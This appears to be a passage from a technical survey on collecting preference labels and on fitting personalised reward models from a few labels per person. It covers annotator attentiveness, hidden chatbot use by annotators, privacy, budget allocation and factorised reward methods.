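*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes a statistical check for labels that users give while using a chatbot. Each comparison pairs answers from two different models, one stronger than the other. Users who pay attention should choose the stronger model's answer more often, while users who click at random should choose it half the time.

Their formula for the chance that a user picks the stronger model, averaged over the user's prompts, is

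1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

where μ is the share of comparisons the stronger model wins across the whole population, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 0.7, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 70% of the time, a half-attentive one 60%, and someone clicking at random 50%. An algorithm estimates how attentiveness is spread over all users, uses that to estimate each user's own attentiveness, then repeats both steps until the estimates settle. The platform keeps only labels from users above a chosen level.

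The labels alone can't separate attentiveness from the strength of the model. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ at 0.6, or only 20% attentive with μ at 1. Cai and Li therefore assume in their main analysis that μ is known and the same for every user. They suggest estimating it from a few dozen comparisons judged by engineers or language experts.

The method also needs many labels from each user. Suppose fully attentive users pick the stronger model 70% of the time (μ = 0.7), and a platform keeps everyone who picks it at least 60% of the time. With 20 labels per user, the platform would keep 25% of people who click at random and drop 11% of fully attentive ones. With 100 labels, these error rates fall to about 3% and 1%.

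For individual-level data, the greater problem is that μ describes the population's taste. Suppose 70% of users always prefer the stronger model's thorough answers and 30% always prefer the weaker model's short ones. Then μ is again 0.7, but the second group never picks the stronger model. The lowest attentiveness the formula allows is 0, so the method would treat these users as if they clicked at random and delete all their labels. Cai and Li suggest grouping users when μ varies between them, which could preserve the labels of people who clearly prefer short answers. But the method still couldn't distinguish someone who likes each model's answers about equally often from someone who chooses at random.

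A collector can test whether a person's choices are random by checking whether some of their labels predict the others. If someone picks the weaker model most of the time but picks the shorter answer in 18 of 20 comparisons, their choices aren't random. They could have a real preference for short answers or a lazy habit, so the collector should also use timing and attention checks.

### Annotators who let AI tools answer

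An annotator can also paste the answers into a chatbot and ask which is better. This does more damage to individual-level data than random clicking, because it is harder to notice. The chatbot will pass attention checks, give sensible reasons and be fairly consistent. If 500 annotators use the same chatbot, their labels will agree, and a filter based on agreement will rate them as the best workers in the dataset. A model trained on Ana's labels would then learn the chatbot's preferences and give Ana answers that fit those instead of her own.

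Some projects let annotators use AI tools. Skywork's annotators could use search engines and chatbots to check facts, mathematics and code, but had to make the final decision themselves. Liu and colleagues later tested different labelling methods on pairs that people had already labelled. Combining people with language models raised agreement with the original labels from 81% to 87% on objective questions, but only from 76% to 77% on subjective ones. The original annotators had also been allowed to use AI tools, which may favour the combined method. Even so, the small gain on subjective questions gives little reason to use these tools when the aim is to learn someone's taste.

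Even a suggestion can change what people choose. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 crowdworkers, some of whom saw a language model's suggested labels for subjective tasks. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but made them more confident. People often accepted them, so the overall distribution of labels moved towards the model's. The suggestions were openly part of the task, so the experiment doesn't measure secret use of AI. It does show that asking people to review an AI's choice won't reveal what they would have chosen alone.

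There is less evidence on secret use of language models. Kirk and colleagues told PRISM's participants that the research depended on their own words and that anyone using a language model wouldn't be paid. They then read 100 samples of participants' writing and found none that looked AI-written. With no cases in 100, the true rate could still be around 3%, or higher if the readers missed some. An automatic detector scored 76% of the 46 longer texts at 1% or less. It also scored one comment at 88.1%, though the researchers were confident a person had written it, so removing people based only on a detector's score would exclude some honest ones.

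PRISM collected its data in late 2023, and chatbots have since become better and more widely used. In 2025, Community Alignment removed some annotators partly because its auditors suspected them of using AI to write their reasons. Neither project's checks show how many people used AI to make the choice itself. A click leaves no text to inspect, and someone who copies a chatbot's choice may still write their own reason for it.

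Collectors can make annotators less tempted to have a chatbot do the labeling by paying for their time, keeping sessions short and explaining that there are no right answers. They can also have several chatbots label the same items and look for annotators whose labels match one chatbot's unusually closely. A match isn't proof, since some people would choose the same labels on their own, but it is a reason to check how long those annotators took and how they labeled repeated items.

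### Labels from ordinary product use

A company with a popular chatbot can collect labels without recruiting anyone. ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers and asks the user which is better. Users already have accounts, so the company can link each user's labels over time, and it pays almost nothing per person. Cai and Li point out that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, which may be about subjects that hired annotators don't understand.

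However, the company can't choose who answers or control how carefully they do it. Users who respond may differ from those who ignore the request. Some may respond only when one answer is clearly better, which would make preferences look stronger than they usually are. The number of labels per user will also vary widely. Even among Community Alignment's paid annotators, the busiest completed 249 conversations and the median was 26. Most of LM Arena's unpaid visitors vote too few times to reveal much about themselves.

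Most of the checks used in paid work don't suit ordinary users of a product. Cai and Li note that a platform doesn't control what users ask and can't require them to judge the same answers again. It also can't easily test their attention by inserting irrelevant text, such as a recipe, when they ask for help with an essay. Cai and Li's attentiveness model is designed for this situation, but it requires showing users answers from a weaker model, which makes the product slightly worse during the test.

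As in PRISM, people are hard to compare because they write their own prompts. A practical compromise is to use product labels to track each person's preferences over time, and to pay a smaller group to label shared items, with proper checks on their work. If the company recruits this group from both users who respond in the product and users who don't, the paid labels can also show whether the two differ.

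### Protecting people's privacy

A label with no ID reveals little, but an ID that links it to the same person's other labels, prompts and profile can make the record very revealing. PRISM's profiles include age, gender, ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, country and a short description of the person's values. The ID also links these profiles to conversations about subjects such as abortion, immigration, disputes at work and intimate relationships. A colleague who knows a few of these facts might recognise the person and learn the rest.

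The privacy risk is greatest for people in small groups, whom collectors often try hardest to include. PRISM's country studies recruited one person in Iceland and two in Luxembourg. If the released data includes country, such a participant may be the only one in their category. PRISM left some of its smaller national samples unbalanced by gender because balancing them could have compromised participants' privacy.

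Automatic searches for personal information catch only the obvious cases. PRISM used software to search participants' text for details such as email addresses and phone numbers, and it flagged 167 pieces of text. The researchers checked them all by hand and found no personal information. But this kind of search would miss a participant's mention of being the only vet in a small town, which reveals more than many phone numbers would.

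Liu and colleagues used a language model to search Skywork's 40 million pairs for personal information, and it flagged about 28,000. Among the more sensitive cases, over 93% contained only fictional usernames or indirect details such as age, gender or date of birth. Such details are fairly harmless on their own in a pooled dataset, but an annotator ID can link a date of birth in one prompt to a job in another and a town in a third.

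#### What collectors withhold

Dataset makers reduce the risk of people being identified in several ways. HH left out annotator IDs altogether. PRISM replaced names with random IDs, didn't collect contact details or IP addresses, and banned users of the data from trying to identify anyone. The ban gives the researchers grounds to object to misuse, but it can't prevent misuse by someone who has downloaded the public file. *SocialPersona* (2026), a benchmark built from social-media profiles, released a subset of text and captions without names or images, and researchers have to apply for access to the full data.

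#### Consent and data-protection law

Informed consent means people know what will happen to their data before they decide to take part. PRISM's consent form explained the task and warned that the models might produce harmful language. It also said the researchers would publish the data under a numerical ID, might send it outside Europe, and would keep the raw data for three years after publication. Participants could answer "prefer not to say" to questions about themselves and had 14 days to withdraw their data. An ethics committee at the University of Oxford reviewed the plan.

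The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally still applies after a collector replaces names with IDs if someone can use other information to connect an ID to a person. It gives extra protection to data about religion, political opinions, ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation, all of which a preference dataset can easily contain. A collector who relies on consent to use such data needs explicit consent, which people can later withdraw.

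Kirk and colleagues promise to remove a participant's entries within 30 days of confirming the participant's identity, even after the dataset's release. To do this, the collector must keep a way to match people to their IDs and guard it carefully. Removal doesn't delete copies that other people have already downloaded. Collectors should explain this plainly in the consent form, because people may reasonably assume that withdrawing deletes every copy of their data.

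A collector can lower these risks by publishing less about each person. Training a personalised model requires each person's ID and labels, but Orlikowski and colleagues' results suggest that demographic details add little once a model has someone's own labels. The collector could therefore share the demographic profiles only with approved researchers who want to check how well the dataset covers different groups. Prompts that people write themselves are harder to protect, because they may contain the most identifying details and the labels make little sense without the prompts. Using shared prompts written by the collector avoids most of that problem, though a series of choices between religious and secular answers can still reveal what someone believes.

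## Dividing a fixed budget between people, items and repeats

A collector who can afford 10,000 labels could get one from each of 10,000 people, 100 from each of 100 people, or something in between. The collector must also decide how many people should label the same item, and whether anyone should label it twice. The best division depends on what the labels are for, because the division that gives the most precise average provides very little information about any particular person.

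### More people or more labels from each

Barreto and colleagues derived a formula for how both numbers affect what a collector can learn about a reward model. Suppose m people, drawn at random from the population, each label n comparisons on their own prompts. The model's training error is its average loss on those labels, and its population error is its average loss over everyone it might serve. If losses run from 0 to 1 and the model was fixed in advance, the gap between the two errors is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

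[g + √(g² + 18 × g × m × (W/n + B))] / (3m)

where g = ln(2/δ), or 3.69 for 95% confidence.

W, the within-person variance, measures how much the model's loss varies across a person's labels, averaged over people. Inconsistent choices and differences in prompt difficulty both raise it. B, the between-person variance, measures how much the average loss differs from person to person. It is high when the model predicts some people well and others badly.

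More labels per person reduce the effect of W, because the formula divides it by n. They don't reduce the effect of B. A hundred labels from Ana show how well the model predicts Ana, but not whether the next person will be like her. With 10,000 labels, W = 0.04 and B = 0.01, the bound works out as follows:

| People (m) | Labels each (n) | W/n + B | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.0500 | 0.006 |
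| 1,000 | 10 | 0.0140 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.0104 | 0.043 |

Even unlimited labels from the 100 people would only lower the last figure to 0.042. The difference is larger between the two ways of collecting 100,000 labels discussed earlier. The bound is 0.004 for 5,000 people who give 20 labels each, and 0.148 for 20 people who give 5,000 each. With these variances, the 100,000 labels from 20 people estimate the population's average loss about as precisely as one label from each of 100 people would.

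For a fixed number of labels, the bound is therefore lowest when every label comes from a different person. Barreto and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be feasible. The result also depends on drawing people at random. If the annotators differ from the model's users, recruiting more of them gives a more precise estimate for the wrong population.

The formula above applies to a model chosen before anyone looks at the labels. Training picks the model that fits the labels best, so its training error is misleadingly low. A second bound accounts for this by making g grow with the logarithm of the number of candidate models. With a million candidates, g rises from 3.7 to 17.5, so choosing from a much larger set of models requires only moderately more data. Adding people still helps more than collecting more labels from each person.

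### Why one label per person can't personalise a model

This is consistent with the earlier results on how little one label per person can reveal, because the bound concerns how closely training error tracks population error. A model can be useless to everyone even when its error is known precisely.

Suppose half the population shares Ana's taste for religious answers and half shares Ben's for secular ones. A pooled model gives each choice a 50% chance, so its loss is the same on every label, and W and B are both zero. With 10,000 people, the bound falls to 0.0002. The collector then knows the model's error almost exactly, even though the model makes the same predictions for Ana and Ben.

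A model that adapts to each person has to learn about that person from their own labels. Barreto and colleagues extend their analysis to such models by treating this learning as part of how the model makes a prediction. Each label used to measure the model's error then requires a separate set of labels from the same person. In their tests with simulated users, 30 labels were enough to adapt a model to a new user. With that many, "one label per person" in the bound would mean collecting 31 labels from each person, 30 to adapt the model and one to measure its error.

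Models that distinguish between users have more possible settings than a pooled model, so they may need more labels to reach the same error if everyone has the same preferences.

### Adding the cost of recruiting people

The bound treats all labels as equally expensive, but a new person's first label costs much more than their second. Let c0 be the cost of recruiting and preparing a person and c1 the cost of each label. The best number of labels per person for estimating a population average follows in three steps:

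1. With m people and n labels each, the variance of the estimated average is (W/n + B) / m.
2. A budget C pays for m = C / (c0 + n × c1) people, so the variance becomes (W/n + B) × (c0 + n × c1) / C.
3. Multiplying out the brackets leaves two parts that depend on n. One is W × c0 / n, which falls as n rises, and the other is B × c1 × n, which grows. Their sum is smallest when they are equal.

Solving for n gives

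n = √((c0 / c1) × (W / B))

As an illustration, take $6 per person, $0.50 per label and a within-person variance four times the between-person variance. The best n is then √(12 × 4), or about 7. With the same variances as before, a budget of $10,000 gives these results:

| Labels each | People | Total labels | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,538 | 1,538 | 0.0057 |
| 7 | 1,052 | 7,364 | 0.0039 |
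| 20 | 625 | 12,500 | 0.0044 |
| 48 | 333 | 15,984 | 0.0057 |

Asking each person for one label spends too much on recruitment, while asking for 48 spends too much on extra labels from people whose views are already well represented. Either approach would need more than twice the budget to match the precision of seven labels per person. At the prices assumed earlier for a 100,000-label collection, about $11 per usable person and $0.20 per label, the best number would rise to 15.

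The exact number of labels per person doesn't matter much. For the same precision, collecting anywhere from 3 to 16 costs at most 17% more than collecting 7. A small pilot is enough to estimate the variance ratio, because assuming a ratio of 4 when it is really 1 or 16 raises the cost by only about 10%.

The ratio depends on the question. If the aim is to estimate A's share of the vote in the earlier example of two camps split 60–40, between-person variance is about two and a half times within-person variance, and the best number of labels per person on that comparison falls to two. If people hardly differ from one another, the formula favours asking a few people for many labels each.

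Personalisation needs more labels from each person than the formula recommends, which makes the estimate of the average less precise for the same budget. At the illustrative prices, spending $10,000 on 50 labels per person gives an estimate only as precise as spending about $4,500 on seven labels per person.

### More items or more annotators per item

So far, each person has labelled different prompts. Having several people label the same item leaves money for fewer items. Two groups of researchers have tested this trade-off on real labels and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

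#### One rating each on more items

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, studied rankings of machine translation systems. Fifteen systems translated 181 documents into German, and 13 translated them into Chinese. Professional translators marked the errors in each translation, and the researchers turned these into scores. Three translators, from a pool of seven for German and six for Chinese, rated every system's version of each document.

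Riley and colleagues simulated smaller studies by sampling from these ratings, then checked pairs of simulated studies to see whether every statistically significant difference in one also appeared, in the same direction, in the other. Studies with one rating per document passed this test more often than studies with two ratings on half as many documents, so they recommend spending the whole budget on more documents.

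They also found that one person should rate all the systems' translations of a given document. For German, this roughly doubled the chance of a stable ranking compared with assigning translations freely. Otherwise, a system can rank higher just because lenient raters happened to rate more of its translations. Preference labels avoid this problem when one annotator sees both answers, but not when different people score them separately.

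#### Many annotators on fewer items

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) recommends more annotators per item. Its main dataset, DICES-350, contains 350 conversations that all 123 annotators labelled for safety. The researchers simulated two models by resampling these labels. The first model's labels came from the same distribution as people's, and the second's had a fraction changed at random, so a good test should find the first model better. They looked for the smallest number of labels that gave a statistically significant result, and for the number of annotators per item that gave the strongest result.

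They ran the simulation both with new annotators for every item and with one group labelling every item. Using one group preserves each person's habits, such as being strict. The researchers measured each model by how far its distribution of labels on each item was from people's. With 1,000 labels and 30% of the second model's labels changed, the best number of annotators per item was 40 with new annotators for every item and 100 with one group. The collector would therefore do better with 10 conversations and 100 people than with 25 conversations and 40 people.

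The change from 40 to 100 is approximate because, above ten annotators, the researchers tested numbers about 20 apart. The true optimum could also be higher than 100, the largest number they tested. The result also depends on the measure. When the researchers scored models on how often the models matched the majority label, the best number was 40 either way, though this took 5,000 labels to reach significance. On a dataset of toxic comments, one annotator per item was best for majority-label accuracy, but the best number for the distribution measure rose from 9 to 20 once the simulation accounted for the same people labelling a whole batch of comments.

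Ignoring who gave each label also makes results look more certain than they are. On the toxic comments, 500 labels seemed enough to compare the models' majority-label accuracy, but the number rose to 2,500 after accounting for labels from the same annotator.

Two earlier studies used simulations that treated each item's labels as independent of other items' labels. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) found that for numerical ratings, adding annotators per item often helped more than adding items. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion for categorical labels, where 1,000 labels could be enough if more than ten people labelled each item.

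#### Why the advice differs

The best way to divide the budget depends partly on what researchers want to measure. Riley and colleagues needed only each system's average score, and every new document adds information about that average. The distribution measure requires knowing how people split on each item. If 70% of people consider a conversation safe, a single label gives an estimate of either 0% or 100%. With ten labels, the estimate has a standard error of 14 percentage points, which falls to about 5 with 100 labels.

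The translators also often ranked the systems differently on a single document, but they mostly agreed once the researchers combined all the documents the translators had in common. Agreement between their rankings, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.40 on single documents to 0.69 overall for German, and from 0.29 to 0.85 for Chinese. Much of their disagreement cancelled out over many documents. Differences in how strictly people judge safety won't cancel out in the same way if the same few people label everything.

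The number of annotators per item can differ from the number of people in the study. Riley and colleagues could collect one rating per document and still use the whole pool of translators. In the DICES simulation that tracked annotators, everyone labelled every item, so including more people meant collecting more labels per item. Part of the benefit of 100 annotators per item comes from having 100 people in the study, and a collector can also include that many people by giving them different items.

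Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, use a formula that separates these effects. It gives the reliability of a ranking, from 0 to 1, when r annotators all rate the same p items:

reliability = S / (S + T/r + U/p + E/(p × r))

S is the variance in the systems' true averages, T is the variance from annotators favouring different systems, U is the variance from systems doing better on some items than on others, and E is the remaining variance. Adding items reduces U/p but doesn't change T/r.

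In one study, three Bangla speakers rated the emojis that eight language models chose for 290 sentences. Reliability was only 0.34. With three annotators, no number of sentences could raise it to the usual target of 0.8, but 27 annotators could reach that target with the same 290 sentences. Removing one annotator changed the top-ranked model in two of the three cases, and Claude 3 Haiku ranged from first to last. Under a conventional test, 19 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly, but none did under a test that treated the annotators as a sample from a larger population.

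Three people are too few to estimate T accurately, and the figure of 27 may well be too low, because the calculation seems to treat all of the spread between the models' average ratings as real differences between the models. Some of that spread comes from which people happened to do the rating. The formula still helps explain both sets of advice. Rating more items once each works best when annotators broadly agree about the systems, while adding people works best when they don't. Preference data about taste are usually closer to the second case.

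### How many people should share an item

When a collector needs shared items, each extra label on an item tends to add less than the one before. Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, measured this by predicting one annotator's emotion label for a line of dialogue from other people's labels for the same line. On IEMOCAP, a collection of recorded conversations, the first extra label multiplied the probability given to the correct answer by about 1.8, and the second multiplied it by a further 1.25. On EmoWOZ, a collection of task-oriented dialogues, the factors were about 1.2 and 1.07. In both datasets, the second label reduced prediction loss only 38% as much as the first did.

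These figures concern what a typical person would say, not what Ana would say.

A collector can also give more labels to the items where they will help most. Wen and colleagues tested this on the task of predicting how annotators would label the next line of a dialogue. It worked better than an even split in two datasets but not in EmoWOZ, where the benefit of extra labels was too hard to predict. Preference collectors may have the same difficulty, since models that use only the text to predict which pairs of answers annotators will disagree on do only moderately better than chance.

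Methods that save money on pooled labels can be harmful when the goal is to learn individual preferences. In *Minority Reports*, Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) predicted which workers would disagree with the majority about an image and cancelled those tasks before anyone did them. This removed over 35% of the planned labels while preserving more than 99.9% of the majority verdicts. The savings are real for questions such as whether an image shows a pedestrian, but for preferences the method has the same drawback as the agreement filters described earlier.

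Small panels can be enough for narrower tasks. *AltRA-Test* (2026) provides a test of whether a language model can stand in for human annotators. It recommends at least 100 items and uses panels of three in its main experiments. Models that passed with 300 items had usually passed with about 100. Three labels are too few to show how opinion divides on a single item, but the test combines evidence from all the items.

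### How many repeats to buy

Repeat labels add little to an average, but a collector needs some to measure persistent disagreement, the part that comes from stable differences between people. Between-person disagreement is how often two people choose differently, and within-person inconsistency is how often one person chooses differently on two occasions. For a comparison between two answers,

between-person disagreement − within-person inconsistency = 2 × the variance in people's chances of choosing A

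In the two-camp example, subtracting 14% inconsistency from 50% disagreement leaves 36 percentage points of persistent disagreement.

A collector can measure average inconsistency with a fairly small share of the budget. If people reverse 32% of their choices, as in the small three-day study described earlier, 100 repeats are enough to estimate that rate to within about 9 percentage points, and 1,000 to within about 3, at 95% confidence. At $0.50 each, 1,000 repeats cost $500. Five repeats from each of 200 people give a better estimate of the average than 100 from each of ten, because some people are more consistent than others. Spacing the repeats out so that people forget their first choice may require a second session, which adds to the cost per person.

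Ten repeats from one person would estimate that person's inconsistency only to within about 29 points. They can contribute to a population estimate, but they aren't enough to label an individual unreliable.

### Recommended allocations

The table divides $10,000 at the illustrative prices of $6 per person and $0.50 per label. It assumes a variance ratio of 4 for the first three purposes. Real prices and a pilot would change all the numbers. The 50 labels for fitting individuals are the 30 that worked with simulated users plus 20 to test the result. The allocation for persistent disagreement assumes people can do the repeats without a costly second session.

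| Purpose | People | Labels each | Items | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging preferences over a population | 1,052 | 7 | Different prompts for each person | None |
| Comparing models by average preference | 1,052 | 7 | Different prompts for each person, who judges all the models on each one | None |
| Comparing models with the spread of people's opinions | 1,052 | 7 | About 147 shared items, with 50 people on each | None |
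| Fitting individuals | 322 | 50 | Varied prompts on subjects each person is likely to ask about | A few, as a check on consistency |
| Measuring persistent disagreement | 625 | 20 | 375 shared items, with 25 people on each | 5 of each person's 20 labels |

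## Fitting a model to a few labels per person

Even the 50 labels per person budgeted above for fitting are too few to train a separate reward model for each person. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) points out that reward models typically need thousands of comparisons.

A developer could adapt a pretrained reward model to Ana by retraining only its last layer, which has 4,096 weights in the model that Xu and colleagues build on. With 50 comparisons, training can nearly always find weights that reproduce all of Ana's choices, even if she made them by tossing a coin. A perfect fit is therefore poor evidence that the model will predict her next choices. In tests by Shenfeld and colleagues, separate models for each person needed about 25 times as many labels from each to match a method that shares information between people.

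### Shared directions and personal weights

The common remedy is to assume that people differ in only a few ways. Everyone shares a small set of reward directions, each of which scores answers on some quality, and a short list of weights describes each person:

score for person i = w_i1 × f_1(prompt, answer) + … + w_iB × f_B(prompt, answer)

Here f_1 to f_B are the B shared directions and w_i1 to w_iB are the person's weights. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability as before.

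Suppose the two directions are warmth and religious content, and that Ana's weights on them are 1 and 2, while Ben's are 1 and −2. If a religious answer is 0.5 points less warm than a secular one and 1 point higher on religious content, Ana scores it 1.5 points higher (−0.5 + 2), so she chooses it 82% of the time. Ben scores it 2.5 points lower (−0.5 − 2), so he chooses it 8% of the time.

Nobody has to name the directions in advance. A developer learns them from the labels in two stages:

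1. **Learning the directions.** Training adjusts the directions and all the annotators' weights together, until the model gives a high probability to the choices each person made.
2. **Fitting a new person.** The developer freezes the directions and fits only the new person's weights, using that person's labels. With five directions, 50 labels have to determine five numbers instead of 4,096.

Three groups proposed this design at about the same time. Barreto and colleagues call the directions reward features. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) calls its version low-rank reward modelling, and Shenfeld and colleagues call theirs PReF.

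The second stage is ordinary logistic regression, which reliably finds the best weights for a given set of labels. The first stage is harder because it multiplies unknown directions by unknown weights. Doubling every direction and halving every weight leaves the scores unchanged, and training can settle on poor solutions. PReF starts from a rough factorisation of the table of people's choices and penalises large weights. Both steps made its results more consistent across training runs.

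LoRe instead requires each person's weights to be zero or more and to add up to one, so each person's reward function is a weighted average of the shared ones. Ben's weight of −2 isn't allowed, so LoRe would have to learn one function that favours religious answers and another that favours secular ones, then put most of Ana's weight on one and most of Ben's on the other. LoRe also averages the loss over each person's labels before summing across people, which stops the people with the most labels from dominating the shared functions.

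The number of directions also matters, because too few miss real differences between people and, as Barreto and colleagues warn, too many turn the model back into a collection of separate models. Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit beyond six directions when each person gave 40 labels. Barreto and colleagues needed 32 learned directions to do well on simulated raters who differed on 13 features. For their two datasets of real people, Xu and colleagues used only two directions, with weights that add up to one, so each person is represented by a single number, their position on a line between two reward functions.

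### How much sharing saves in theory

The idea comes from recommender systems, where people rate a small part of a fixed catalogue and the system predicts the rest. Park, Neeman and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Completion*, worked out how many comparisons this takes. They use a table with a row for each person and a column for each item, where each cell holds that person's score for that item. The table has rank r if r directions are enough to produce all the scores.

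If choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and the comparisons are spread fairly evenly over people and items, accurate predictions take about

r × (1 + items / people) × log²(items + people)

comparisons per person, leaving out a constant factor. Modelling each person alone takes about r × items × log(items). With rank 5, 1,000 people and 100 items, natural logarithms give:

- 5 × 1.1 × 49 ≈ 270 comparisons per person with sharing
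- 5 × 100 × 4.6 ≈ 2,300 comparisons per person without it

These figures show how the two approaches scale, but a collector can't use them to plan sample sizes because the missing constants could change both. Park and colleagues also prove that any method needs at least about r × (1 + items / people) comparisons per person, again up to a constant. That is 5.5 in this example, so the gap between 5.5 and 270 comes entirely from the squared logarithm. The theory doesn't settle whether 10 to 50 labels per person are enough.

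The term in brackets shows why having more people helps. The model has to learn each item's position on the five directions from people's labels, and 1,000 people can share that labelling. Once there are many more people than items, each person's labels are used almost entirely to learn their own weights, so recruiting more people hardly reduces the number of labels needed from each. Whatever the number of people, halving the error in the bound takes four times as many comparisons.

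### Why free text needs embeddings

A language model has too many possible answers to list in a table, as Bose and colleagues note, because its vocabulary has at least 32,000 word pieces and an answer can contain thousands of them.

Real datasets have the same problem on a smaller scale. PRISM has about 46 scored answers per person, so at rank 5 even the lower limit is roughly 230 comparisons per person. Only one person scored each answer, so nobody else's labels could help place it on the directions.

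Embeddings avoid this problem. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, and texts with similar content tend to have similar numbers. LoRe computes each direction from the embedding of the prompt and answer, either as a weighted sum or with a small neural network. It can then apply what it learns about religious answers from Ana's prompt about grief to Ben's prompt about a wedding, and it can score a new answer as soon as the language model has computed the embedding.

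Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, analyse theoretically what people can share in a model when features describe the items. In their model, each person has an ideal point among the items and prefers whatever lies closer to it. Everyone shares one distance measure, which determines how much each feature matters and how features combine. With d features, the distance measure has d(d + 1)/2 unknowns and each ideal point has d. Even with error-free measurements, fitting one person's model alone requires d + d(d + 1)/2 of them, while fitting K people together requires d + d(d + 1)/(2K) per person. For 64 features, that is 2,144 measurements for one person alone and about 66 per person for a group of 1,000.

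This saving isn't enough for language models, because each person must still give at least one label per feature. With 4,096 features, Ana would have to give more than 4,000 labels. The embedding has to be reduced to a few directions before 50 labels can be enough.

Embeddings can also lose the information that personalisation needs. Barreto and colleagues refitted the last layer of a reward model trained on pooled labels to each user. The refitted models did no better than the pooled model, and the researchers concluded that features learned without regard to the person don't capture how people differ. But Xu and colleagues improved on pooled models with directions learned from the frozen embeddings of Skywork-Reward-V2, which was also trained on pooled labels. The embeddings probably keep much of the information, but finding it takes many people's labels.

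Even with embeddings, shared items help separate people's tastes from the subjects they chose. Shenfeld and colleagues say most available datasets lack labels from several people on the same pair of answers, which leaves the directions poorly determined. They therefore relied mainly on simulated labels.

### Sharing through a graph

*CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) uses shared items more directly. It builds a graph connecting each person to the answers they chose or rejected, then repeatedly updates each person's description from those answers and each answer's description from the people connected to it. If Ana and Cleo have no labelled answers in common but each shares some with Ben, information can still pass between them through him.

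CoPL describes a new person by finding people who chose some of the same answers and averaging their descriptions, giving more weight to people whose predicted preferences better match the new person's labels. This requires no further training. In one test it reached 61.6% accuracy, compared with 59.2% when the researchers fitted the new person's description by optimisation.

The method needs different people to label the same pairs of answers. In the tests with eight labels per person, 10,000 simulated users shared 25,993 pairs, so each pair had about three labels. PRISM has no such overlap, so its graph would split into 1,500 pieces.

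### Pseudo-labels

Generating answers is much cheaper than getting people to judge them. Xu and colleagues' PerSPL uses a large pool of unlabelled answers and predicts how each person would judge them. The pool is the same for everyone and has only one answer per example, with no second answer for comparison.

That causes a difficulty, because comparisons fix only the difference between two scores. A model can score one prompt's answers 101 and 100 and another's 1 and 0, and predict both choices correctly. But the rejected answer to the first prompt then scores far above the preferred answer to the second, so no single cut-off can separate answers Ana would like from those she wouldn't. PerSPL deals with this as follows:

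1. It trains directions and weights on the real labels, with a penalty that pulls the average score of each pair towards zero. In the example, both pairs would move towards 0.5 and −0.5.
2. For each person, it estimates how likely an answer with a given score is to be one that the person chose.
3. It adds a pseudo-label to any answer in the pool for which this estimate is confidently high or low, and ignores the rest.
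4. It retrains from scratch on the real labels and pseudo-labels together, then repeats the process.

Without the penalty, pseudo-labels lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points for people in the training data. With it, they raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points for those people and by 0 to 0.6 points for new ones. Small gains make sense, because a pseudo-label only repeats the model's existing prediction about Ana. Choi and colleagues found that pseudo-labels from their graph lowered accuracy by 0.3 and 1.0 points.

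Pseudo-labels seem to help more when real labels are noisy. They added 3.2 points when 20% of simulated users' labels were reversed. The gain fell to 0.7 when all the unlabelled answers came from language models that hadn't produced any of the labelled ones.

### Results on real and simulated people

The table gives results for people whose labels were not used to learn the directions. Accuracy is the share of choices predicted correctly. The Reddit data are comparisons of summaries. Chatbot Arena is the former name of LM Arena.

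| Method | Labels from each new person | Whose choices | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward features, Barreto and colleagues | 10 | Simulated raters | About 70% accuracy | About 50% for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, shown the same ten labels |
| PReF, Shenfeld and colleagues | 5 | Language models, on PRISM's prompts | Beats unpersonalised answers 76.7% of the time | 61.9% using instructions that participants wrote |
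| PReF | 15 | 28 real volunteers | Beats GPT-4o 67% of the time | 50% if people had no preference |
| CoPL, Choi and colleagues | 8 | Simulated users of two types | 63.9% accuracy | 62.8% pooled |
| CoPL | 16 | Simulated users of four types | 61.6% accuracy | 55.7% pooled |
| LoRe, tested by Xu and colleagues | 9 | Simulated users (PersonalLLM) | 94.0% accuracy | 89.0% pooled |
| LoRe | 50 | 20 real people (Reddit) | 68.4% accuracy | 64.3% pooled |
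| LoRe | 12 | 19 real people (Chatbot Arena) | 78.4% accuracy | 78.1% pooled |
| PerSPL, Xu and colleagues | 9 | Simulated users (PersonalLLM) | 95.5% accuracy | 89.0% pooled |
| PerSPL | 50 | 20 real people (Reddit) | 70.1% accuracy | 64.3% pooled |
| PerSPL | 12 | 19 real people (Chatbot Arena) | 81.0% accuracy | 78.1% pooled |

The evidence from real people is limited. Chatbot Arena supplied 571 test comparisons for 38 people, half of them new, so PerSPL's lead of 2.9 points over the pooled model is about eight choices. Xu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals from differences between five training runs, which reflect luck in training but not how the result would change with a different 19 people. The next section covers a re-evaluation of LoRe and tests that found no gains on real data.

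Pseudo-labels account for only a small part of PerSPL's lead over LoRe on the Reddit data. For people in the training data, LoRe reached 65.3% and PerSPL 70.7%, but a version of PerSPL trained only on real labels, with the same kind of directions and weights as LoRe, reached 69.5%. The rest of the lead apparently comes from details of the training procedure.

In PReF's test with volunteers, each person made 30 choices. The first 15 were used to fit their weights, and the rest compared personalised answers with GPT-4o's ordinary ones. Volunteers preferred the personalised answers, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77% for how often they chose them. But some of the changes may have pleased nearly everyone. The test could have measured how much of the gain was personal by also showing each person answers fitted to someone else's weights.

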